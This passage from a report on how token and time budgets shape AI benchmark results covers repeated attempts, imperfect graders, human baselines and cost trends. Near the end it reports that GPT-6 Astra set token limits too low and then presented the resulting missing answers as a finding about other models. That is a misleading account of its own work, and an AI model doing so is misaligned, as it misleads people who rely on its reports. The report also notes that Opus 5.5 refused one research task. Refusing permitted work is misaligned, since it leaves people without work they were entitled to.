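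The researchers counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached the limit. By that measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten that took the capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

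Some of the curves are flat because models stop producing new ideas long before they run out of tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92 per cent of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer. TerminalBench attempts used up the budget much more often, which fits the continued gains on that benchmark.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. The other benchmarks showed no significant effect of feedback on whether a model eventually succeeded. A model working on TerminalBench can run its program and see what happens, so it may already get much of the information feedback would provide.

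### What improved from one model to the next

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks its predecessors could not, because it succeeds more often on tasks that were already possible, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a success takes.

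Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the chance that a model could solve a problem of average difficulty rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 49 points on the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, while efficiency improved on only four of the six.

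The assumption that models will soon do quickly what they now do slowly concerns the same work taking less time and compute. The tasks that every model could solve are therefore the best test of it in this study.

| Benchmark | Tasks every model solved | Tokens the newest model needed, compared with the oldest | Time for a tenfold saving at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 27 of 71 | 40 per cent | 2.5 years |
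| TerminalBench | 50 of 86 | 61 per cent | 3.9 years |
| HealthBench | 22 of 100 | 63 per cent | 4.1 years |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 71 of 100 | 78 per cent | 7.9 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39 of 100 | No clear change | – |

FrontierMath is missing because all the models solved only four of its problems, too few for an estimate. The last column is a rough projection from models released over ten to twelve months, and the tasks that even the oldest model could solve are probably the easier ones. The column also counts tokens, not money, so it leaves out price changes. Still, if a system needed ten times a person's budget, token savings alone would take years to bring it down to the person's budget on most of these benchmarks.

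On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models answered more questions without clearly using fewer tokens on the questions earlier models could already answer. A rising score at a fixed budget therefore does not by itself show that slow successes are becoming fast. Much of the progress in this period turned failures into successes, and someone who saw the earlier model fail had no slow success to extrapolate from. Some successes also do not carry over to the next model. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

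A success that takes many tokens is not necessarily slow, however. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now use more compute per task. They may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may be using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, for instance, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, but AISI notes that the work would have taken an engineer weeks.

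Several later results from 2026 are more favourable to the assumption. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a way to train software agents to recover from their own failed attempts. To solve half of the test set, the model needed about 8.2 million tokens per task before training and 3.2 million after. To solve 60 per cent, it needed 13.6 million before and 5.1 million after. A standard training method had already cut the tokens needed to solve half the set to 4.4 million per task, so the new method accounts for only part of the reduction. These figures exclude the compute used for training.

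*EdgeBench* (2026) instead holds time fixed, measuring how much agents improve their results on 18 tasks in two hours. That improvement grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. More frequent submissions don't fully explain the growth, since a larger fraction of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best result.

In *OpenRUA* (2026), language models controlled robots. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24 per cent of its attempts, at $93.30 per success, and Fable 5.1 in 75 per cent, at $11.20 per success. Sonnet 5 costs less per token, but it needed a median of 301 turns per attempt, compared with 73 for Fable 5.1, and its failed attempts added to the cost of each success. The two models are in different price classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate progress over time.

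Extra training can also replace some inference compute, as it did in Hex. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. That is more than the factor of 15 in Jones's Hex experiments, though it varies by task. The paper also finds that performance levels off once the number of tokens is large enough, in every release period it covers. A less-trained model therefore cannot always catch up by using more inference compute.

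### Cyber tasks and time horizons

Very large budgets have helped most clearly on cyber tasks. In a joint experiment in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks. That increase is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 3.4 per cent of the tasks.

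Earlier models showed much less of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, found that most of the models it tested levelled off far below their token limits. Even in 2026, a larger budget did not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens on Cybench, another set of security tasks. One model regularly reached the limit, but the extra tokens barely changed its success rate.

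Where a larger budget helps, it also lengthens a model's estimated time horizon. Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a low limit turns successes on the longest tasks into failures but leaves results on short tasks unchanged. The fitted curve then crosses the chosen success rate at a shorter task length. At an 80 per cent success rate, AISI estimated that the leading models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

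The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the lower limit. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its regular measurements because models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. The high-budget result is therefore better evidence for the direction and rough size of the effect than for an exact number of hours.

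A larger budget also raised results in another security study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research put two models' horizons at about three hours, at a success rate of 50 per cent and with 2 million tokens per task. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that rerunning one model's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Rerunning only the failures exaggerates the budget's effect, because some of those tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt with the original limit.

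Raising the budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's article on the AISI study gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Over a year, a doubling every 45 days would multiply the horizon by about 280, compared with about 24 for a doubling every 80 days.

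The trend with 50 million tokens is the better guide to what a well-funded user can do. The slower trend is more relevant to the assumption that AI work gets cheaper, because it shows how quickly models become able to do longer tasks on the same modest budget.

### Why the curves look logarithmic

In several of these results, success rises by a similar amount each time the budget doubles. Averaging over many tasks can produce this pattern even if no single task follows it.

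Repeated independent attempts are the simplest case. For a task with success probability p = 0.01, the earlier formula for k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a 1 per cent chance of at least one success in one attempt, 10 per cent in ten, 63 per cent in 100 and almost 100 per cent in 1,000. Plotted against k on a logarithmic axis, this chance follows an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, climbs steeply around k = 1/p and then levels off. For any small p, raising the chance from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 22 times as many attempts.

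Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of five kinds of task, with success probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts per task | Success on a task with p = 0.01 | Average success on the mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 93% |

From 10 attempts to 10,000, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points to the average, because it lets the model solve another fifth of the tasks. The slope of the line equals the share of tasks in each tenfold band of difficulty, so it depends on the designers' choice of tasks as well as on the model. The line flattens when the next band contains no tasks.

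AlphaCode, an early program-writing system from DeepMind, improved in much the same way. Kapoor and colleagues, quoted in a METR (2026) review of ways to measure ability, report that its accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million. From 1,000 to a million retries, each tenfold increase added about five percentage points.

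*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested the explanation on individual tasks. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the measure of failure fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The same measure for the average success rate fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because many of the problems had a very low chance of success. When the paper examined repeated attempts to make models break their safety rules, one model, Llama 3 8B, lacked this long tail of very low success rates, and its average did not follow a power law.

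Giving a model one long attempt has a different effect from giving it many short ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little between successful attempts on a logarithmic scale, so its chance of success rises steeply around a characteristic token budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports the same pattern when a model's reasoning length is capped. Accuracy is near zero when the cap is below the length a solution needs, rises sharply around that length and then levels off.

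In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents had to build simulations of electrical circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, one of 48 attempts succeeded. When the limit was doubled, 32 of 62 did. Agents that failed under the smaller limit had typically used up their tokens before writing anything. Two independent attempts at the smaller limit would have had about a 4 per cent chance of success, compared with 52 per cent for one attempt using the same total number of tokens. It would have taken about 35 of the shorter attempts to match that.

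That experiment also bears on whether agents hurry when they expect a small budget. The researchers repeated some runs in which they still told the agent that its limit was 115,000 tokens but let it use 230,000. All four attempts succeeded, so the real limit seems to have mattered more than the stated one, although four attempts are very few.

Success rates on individual tasks rise steeply at different budgets, and together they form a smooth line across a benchmark. The line doesn't reliably predict results on any particular task, where doubling the budget again may do nothing or may make success likely. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore found it hard to predict which new tasks the next model would solve. Still, twenty runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models by overall performance, even though the full evaluation used five runs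 of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks.

### One long attempt or several

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with the full token limit to ten attempts with a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
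|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the token budget among several attempts helped once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, it helped only once the total reached 9 or 10 million, because with smaller totals each attempt ended too soon. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget. Three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt, which suggests that they were better than older models at recovering from a bad start.

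In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to problems that have no single correct answer, such as packing shapes as tightly as possible. They gave four agents 14 such problems and up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. An automatic evaluator scored every intermediate solution. To put different problems on one scale, the researchers converted these scores into Elo ratings, treating a comparison between two solutions as a game that the better solution wins.

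The Elo advantage from extra independent attempts can be calculated exactly. Suppose one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, with the quality of every attempt drawn from the same distribution. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Setting this equal to the expected score in the Elo formula gives a rating difference of 400·log₁₀(n/m). Ten times as many attempts add 400 points, and twice as many add about 120.

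At smaller budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing an attempt was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, all four agents were still improving across the combined problems, but below that rate, so fresh attempts would have been a better use of the additional tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and has more trouble abandoning it as its record of past work grows.

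On a problem about packing irregular pieces, one agent passed this point at 38 million tokens. The researchers then tried six ways of splitting 100 million tokens into attempts. Three attempts worked best, scoring 264 points above one long attempt and 355 above ten short ones. A 264-point lead means that the three attempts would produce a better solution than the one long attempt about 82 per cent of the time. The paper presents this as a successful prediction, but its formula divides 100 by 38 and rounds down, which gives two attempts, not three. The experiment is stronger evidence that an intermediate number of attempts works well than that anyone can calculate that number in advance.

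### Imperfect checkers

These calculations assume that something reliably identifies the best answer. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The model keeps trying until the checker accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f, so the final answer is right with probability

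p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so a larger budget makes the checker more likely to accept an answer but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. With f at 1 per cent, the accepted answer is right 92 per cent of the time if p is 10 per cent, half the time if p is 1 per cent, and 9 per cent of the time if p is 0.1 per cent. Accepted answers are therefore wrong most often on the hardest tasks, where a model needs the most attempts.

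Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that imperfect checkers limit the value of repeated attempts in this way. Their argument also supports Narayanan's doubt that more computing alone would make a shopping agent reliable. If the agent checks its work three times and makes the same mistake each time, the extra checks use more computing without making it much more reliable.

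Without a checker, a system can choose the answer that occurs most often. This works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 30 per cent of attempts give the right answer and 40 per cent give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong choice almost certain. In the 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues that METR quotes, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. Choosing answers by vote or with a model trained to rate them stopped helping beyond several hundred attempts.

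A checker's errors can also distort benchmark results. McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model to grade Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a check with two stronger models showed that it had wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers. Over ten attempts, that error rate would add at most about half a point, far less than the 19-point gain observed from dividing the budget.

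The gain on HealthBench is less secure. The grader's scores differed from those of the stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1. The study argues that these errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high. But a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts scores above 0.38, so an upward error can create a success that downward errors on other attempts cannot remove. With errors of this size, a reply that deserved 0.2 would pass about 23 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such replies would pass about 92 per cent of the time. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces the effect, but part of the 28-point gain may still come from grader error.

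### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) documents cases in which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. McFadyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that long attempts can do harm.

To see when this happens, suppose that each further round of reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability u and spoils a right one with probability v. After many rounds, accuracy approaches u/(u + v), whatever it was at the start. If both probabilities are 5 per cent, it approaches 50 per cent, so more reasoning raises the accuracy of a model that began at 30 per cent and lowers that of one that began at 70 per cent. An agent that can run a test after each change has a much lower v, because the test shows when a change breaks something that worked.

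This may explain why counting only a model's final answer lowered scores most on HealthBench and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the submitted answers, which recovered much of the lost accuracy on some benchmarks.

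## People and AI compared at equal time or compute

Claims that AI has reached human level compare a system with people, who also do better work with more time. A fair comparison therefore needs a budget for each side, and the winner can depend on how large that budget is, as may have happened in correspondence chess. The unit matters too, since a fast but expensive system will compare better with people at equal hours than at equal spending.

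### Experts with a deadline

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that sets a time limit for the humans being compared. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to write short articles and sit exams, and a one-month AGI would have to found a company or make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought AI systems in 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

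The definition sets no limit for the machine. A system that needed a month to beat experts who had an hour would still count as a one-hour AGI. When a commenter called it cheating to hold only the person to one second, Ngo replied that this was the whole point of the framework. He expected that getting a system to do a task at all would usually be the hard part, and that a system able to do it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's compute. This is close to the assumption that AI will soon do quickly what it first does slowly. But even a tiny share of the world's compute can cost more than an expert's salary.

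The same commenter doubted that the time a task takes a person is an adequate measure of its difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new laser sensor might each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought it would need new algorithms to do the research. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible for AI at once, though he expected them to come closer together than people would otherwise predict.

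### RE-Bench

METR set time limits for both people and AI in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. In one task, participants write a faster program for a graphics chip. In another, they look for the best settings for a large training run but can experiment only with small runs. An automatic scorer gives 0 to the starting solution and 1 to a strong reference solution. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

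| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents scored four times as high as the experts at 2 hours, but half as high at 32 hours. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most when an expert had barely had time to read the code. The experts gained more than the agents from additional time.

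Each 32-hour result is the best score from several shorter attempts. The researchers divided an agent's total time into many short attempts, for example 64 attempts of half an hour, and kept the best score. For the experts, they took the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. The expected best score can be estimated by averaging the best scores from all possible selections of a given size from a pool of recorded attempts. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the best of two is 0.4 for one of the three possible pairs and 0.9 for the other two, so the average is about 0.73.

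Keeping the best attempt is realistic here because agents can see their scores as they work, so a simple program could start new attempts and submit the best result. But the experts' figure is for four people working separately. One expert who continued for four days might have done better by building on earlier work, or worse by staying with a poor approach.

METR's researchers did not expect the agents to gain so much from extra attempts. According to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post on the blog of the METR researcher Joel Becker, the team thought these tasks were far beyond models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the first graphs showed steady improvement, everyone assumed that the curves would soon level off. They perhaps flattened slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but kept rising as more data came in.

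A single attempt typically leveled off, even on a logarithmic time axis, so the continued gains came from starting over and keeping the best result. A commenter on the post expected such gains to be logarithmic at best, and probably somewhat worse. The reversal in the table also holds despite the team's mistake, because the experts' scores rose faster than the agents' scores, which kept rising too.

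### Unequal budgets in other tests

The same post describes several benchmarks that give people and agents very different budgets. In OpenAI's PaperBench, where the task is to replicate machine-learning papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctorates in the field scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the people had four times as long. According to the post, this difference in time was reasonable for April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours, but models a year later could probably have used much more time.

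People and AI agents may put in different amounts of effort even under equal limits. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one chip to improve a language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's coding models stopped after two to four hours on average. In WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take a person a few hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

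In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people and AI agents by what they achieve for the same money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people start to achieve more than an AI agent (METR, 2026). METR finds this budget by plotting performance against spending for both and locating the point where the curves cross.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars for individual models, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. Agents were therefore more cost-effective than people for only a small part of the work. However, the newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8,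 and several stronger models had appeared by the time of the article.

### TasteVal

A more recent experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), fixes the compute available for experiments. It isolates what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results. This is one of the abilities that matter for AI research, and by November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were describing those abilities as increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

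TasteVal has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a graphics chip made for data centres, and take up to 120 hours overall. The 40 hours include experiments and scoring but not the model's own reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

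The experts and the models describe each experiment in words instead of writing code, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. This keeps programming skill from deciding the outcome. The agent isn't told whether its instructions come from a person. A language model rejects any description that leaves research decisions to the coding agent. Another checks the agent's reports, and the agent has to rewrite any that suggest further experiments.

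The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose each full attempt counts as 40 hours of compute. If the expert's final score is lower and the model reached that score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's final score is lower and the expert reached that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

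This rule counts the lower-scoring attempt's whole budget, even if that attempt stopped improving early. For example, an expert might reach a final score after 15 hours. A model that reached the same score after 20 hours and then exceeded it would receive a multiplier of 2, although the expert reached that score sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, first over a model's six attempts at each task and then over tasks, so that multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average to 1. Comparison with the experts no longer shows how far the strongest models have surpassed them, so they compare these models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, using other models that can be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion between neighbouring reference points varies up to ninefold across tasks.

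| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 thus needed less than half as much compute as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for the multiplier. This result covers seven of the eight tasks because Opus 5.5 refused one. Unlike in RE-Bench, the ranking did not reverse at longer budgets. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results for limits from 10 to 40 hours, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

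The last two columns of the table show very different rates of progress. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13 per cent, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Where a capability curve is nearly flat, a small gain in quality corresponds to a large saving in compute. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score relative to the experts has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

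This is some of the clearest evidence that AI can soon reach expert quality on less than an expert's budget. However, it doesn't show that the earlier models only needed more computing to do the same. The multiplier of 0.07 for o1 means that the experts needed 7 per cent of its computing to match its final score. With 14 times as much computing, o1 might still not have matched the experts, since older models like it often struggled to improve much on their first solution.

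Holding experimental compute equal also does not limit how long the models can reason. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. A version that had to keep reasoning while experiments ran was more efficient by a further factor of about 1.4 on six of the tasks and cost 53 per cent more, though the difference in efficiency could be due to chance. The models still cost far less than people. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

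### Weak points on the human side

TasteVal compares a typical attempt by a model with the best of about three attempts by people. This baseline is demanding, because a single attempt by a model as good as the average expert would beat the best of three experts only a quarter of the time. The baseline also depends on which experts took part. A fourth expert of equal ability would have a one-in-four chance of setting a new best on any task, which would raise the baseline on about two of the eight tasks. The reported interval for Opus 5.5 does not include this uncertainty because it treats the human results as fixed.

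A budget also doesn't measure how hard people tried. Someone hired for a few days has less reason to persist than a researcher whose career depends on the project. TasteVal's experts seem to have taken the work seriously. They worked a median of 67 hours, and all of them used a channel for asking about the progress of experiments, asking a median of 28 questions per attempt. The models used the channel at least once in 69 per cent of their attempts.

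Having to work through a coding agent may still have lowered people's results more than the models'. The experts had 5.6 descriptions rejected per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary detail. Rejections used none of the chip time, and they became much rarer as people got used to the system. To check whether the division of labour held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself, and its multiplier changed only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.80. They did not repeat this check with people.

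### Weeks of programming in 14 hours

Human baselines become expensive for larger projects. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, relies on estimates of human time instead. A model has to rebuild an existing program without its source code or internet access, and the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on a large set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

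Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The result passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. With a 40-hour week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 times as long as the model took. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal uses for its experts, even 80 hours would cost about $9,500.

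By these estimates, the model succeeded quickly, but evaluators could see this only because they allowed an unusually large budget. Many programming benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task, which is at most 4 per cent of what this attempt cost. In the MirrorCode paper, models could use up to 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. The public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. One attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600, so the leaderboard's time limit would have stopped it 12 days early.

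Even with a large budget, the models could not produce every program. When the full benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 led with 56 per cent, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that every model failed on the most complex tasks. According to the announcement quoted in Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

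The models may also have seen the original programs during training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorised code, and models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen but failed to rebuild some that did not pass. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, although it could have helped with some. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone who helped make the tasks wrote that they had turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks than hoped.

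### Work without an automatic score

In MirrorCode, a model sees which tests its program fails, and in TasteVal it gets a quick, reliable score after each experiment. Researchers rarely get either kind of feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts never attempted this harder version. METR has likewise found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

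Agents have also had trouble turning a large budget into new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best agents achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 solutions by models in TasteVal and found no component new to the research literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' solutions. Forty hours of computing on one chip may be too little for models or experts to invent much.

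Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026. Reviewers marked the results against the standard they apply to employees, where 100 per cent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 per cent. In November, six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, also fell short of the standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

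In one failure in the October round, GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a small experiment on other models, set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do.

A model that scores 65 per cent may save less than 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that it may have met the easier requirements, and that a person would still have to find and correct each mistake. The time budget should include this checking and repair, which can take longer than the time the model saved. The model is more likely to save time once its output is usually good enough to accept. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

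## Records of cost over the years

The cost of a fixed AI result, such as a score of 75 per cent on a particular exam, can fall quickly while each new record costs more than the last. These two trends are easy to confuse when people ask whether AI work is getting cheaper. Suppose a company sets a record this year at $100 per task. Next year anyone can match that result for $10 per task, but the new record costs $1,000 per task.

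The assumption that slow successes soon become fast ones is about reaching a fixed result. The cost of new records also matters, because it determines how far the price has to fall before AI competes with people. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, described both trends and noted that thorough tests of the best models may cost evaluators millions of dollars a year, but that without them it is hard to foresee the effects of abilities that will soon be cheap.

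### ARC-AGI-1, from $4,560 to $11.64 a puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of small grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which is meant to make preparation useless. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 per cent.

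ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives results on 100 puzzles for two budgets. Only the smaller budget met the organisation's $10,000 limit.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
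| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so all the extra compute went to running more attempts in parallel. Using about 172 times the compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling.

A year later ARC Prize tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 a puzzle. Willison quotes ARC Prize as calling this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so the model still cost about 2.3 times as much as a person, but the fall from about 900 times strongly supports the assumption.

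The factor of 390 depends on an assumed price, because nobody could buy the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. In March 2025 the organisation estimated the cost from the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. One row of its results, for a different set of puzzles, seems to have kept the old price, since it lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At that price the larger run would have cost $34,200 a puzzle, and the factor would have been about 2,900.

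The saving also depends on the starting point. With the larger budget, o3 was on a nearly flat part of its capability curve, which makes the saving look large, as it did in TasteVal. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much as o3 on the smaller budget and scored about 15 points higher. The figure of 390 is therefore a reasonable estimate for scores near 88 per cent, but not for 75 per cent.

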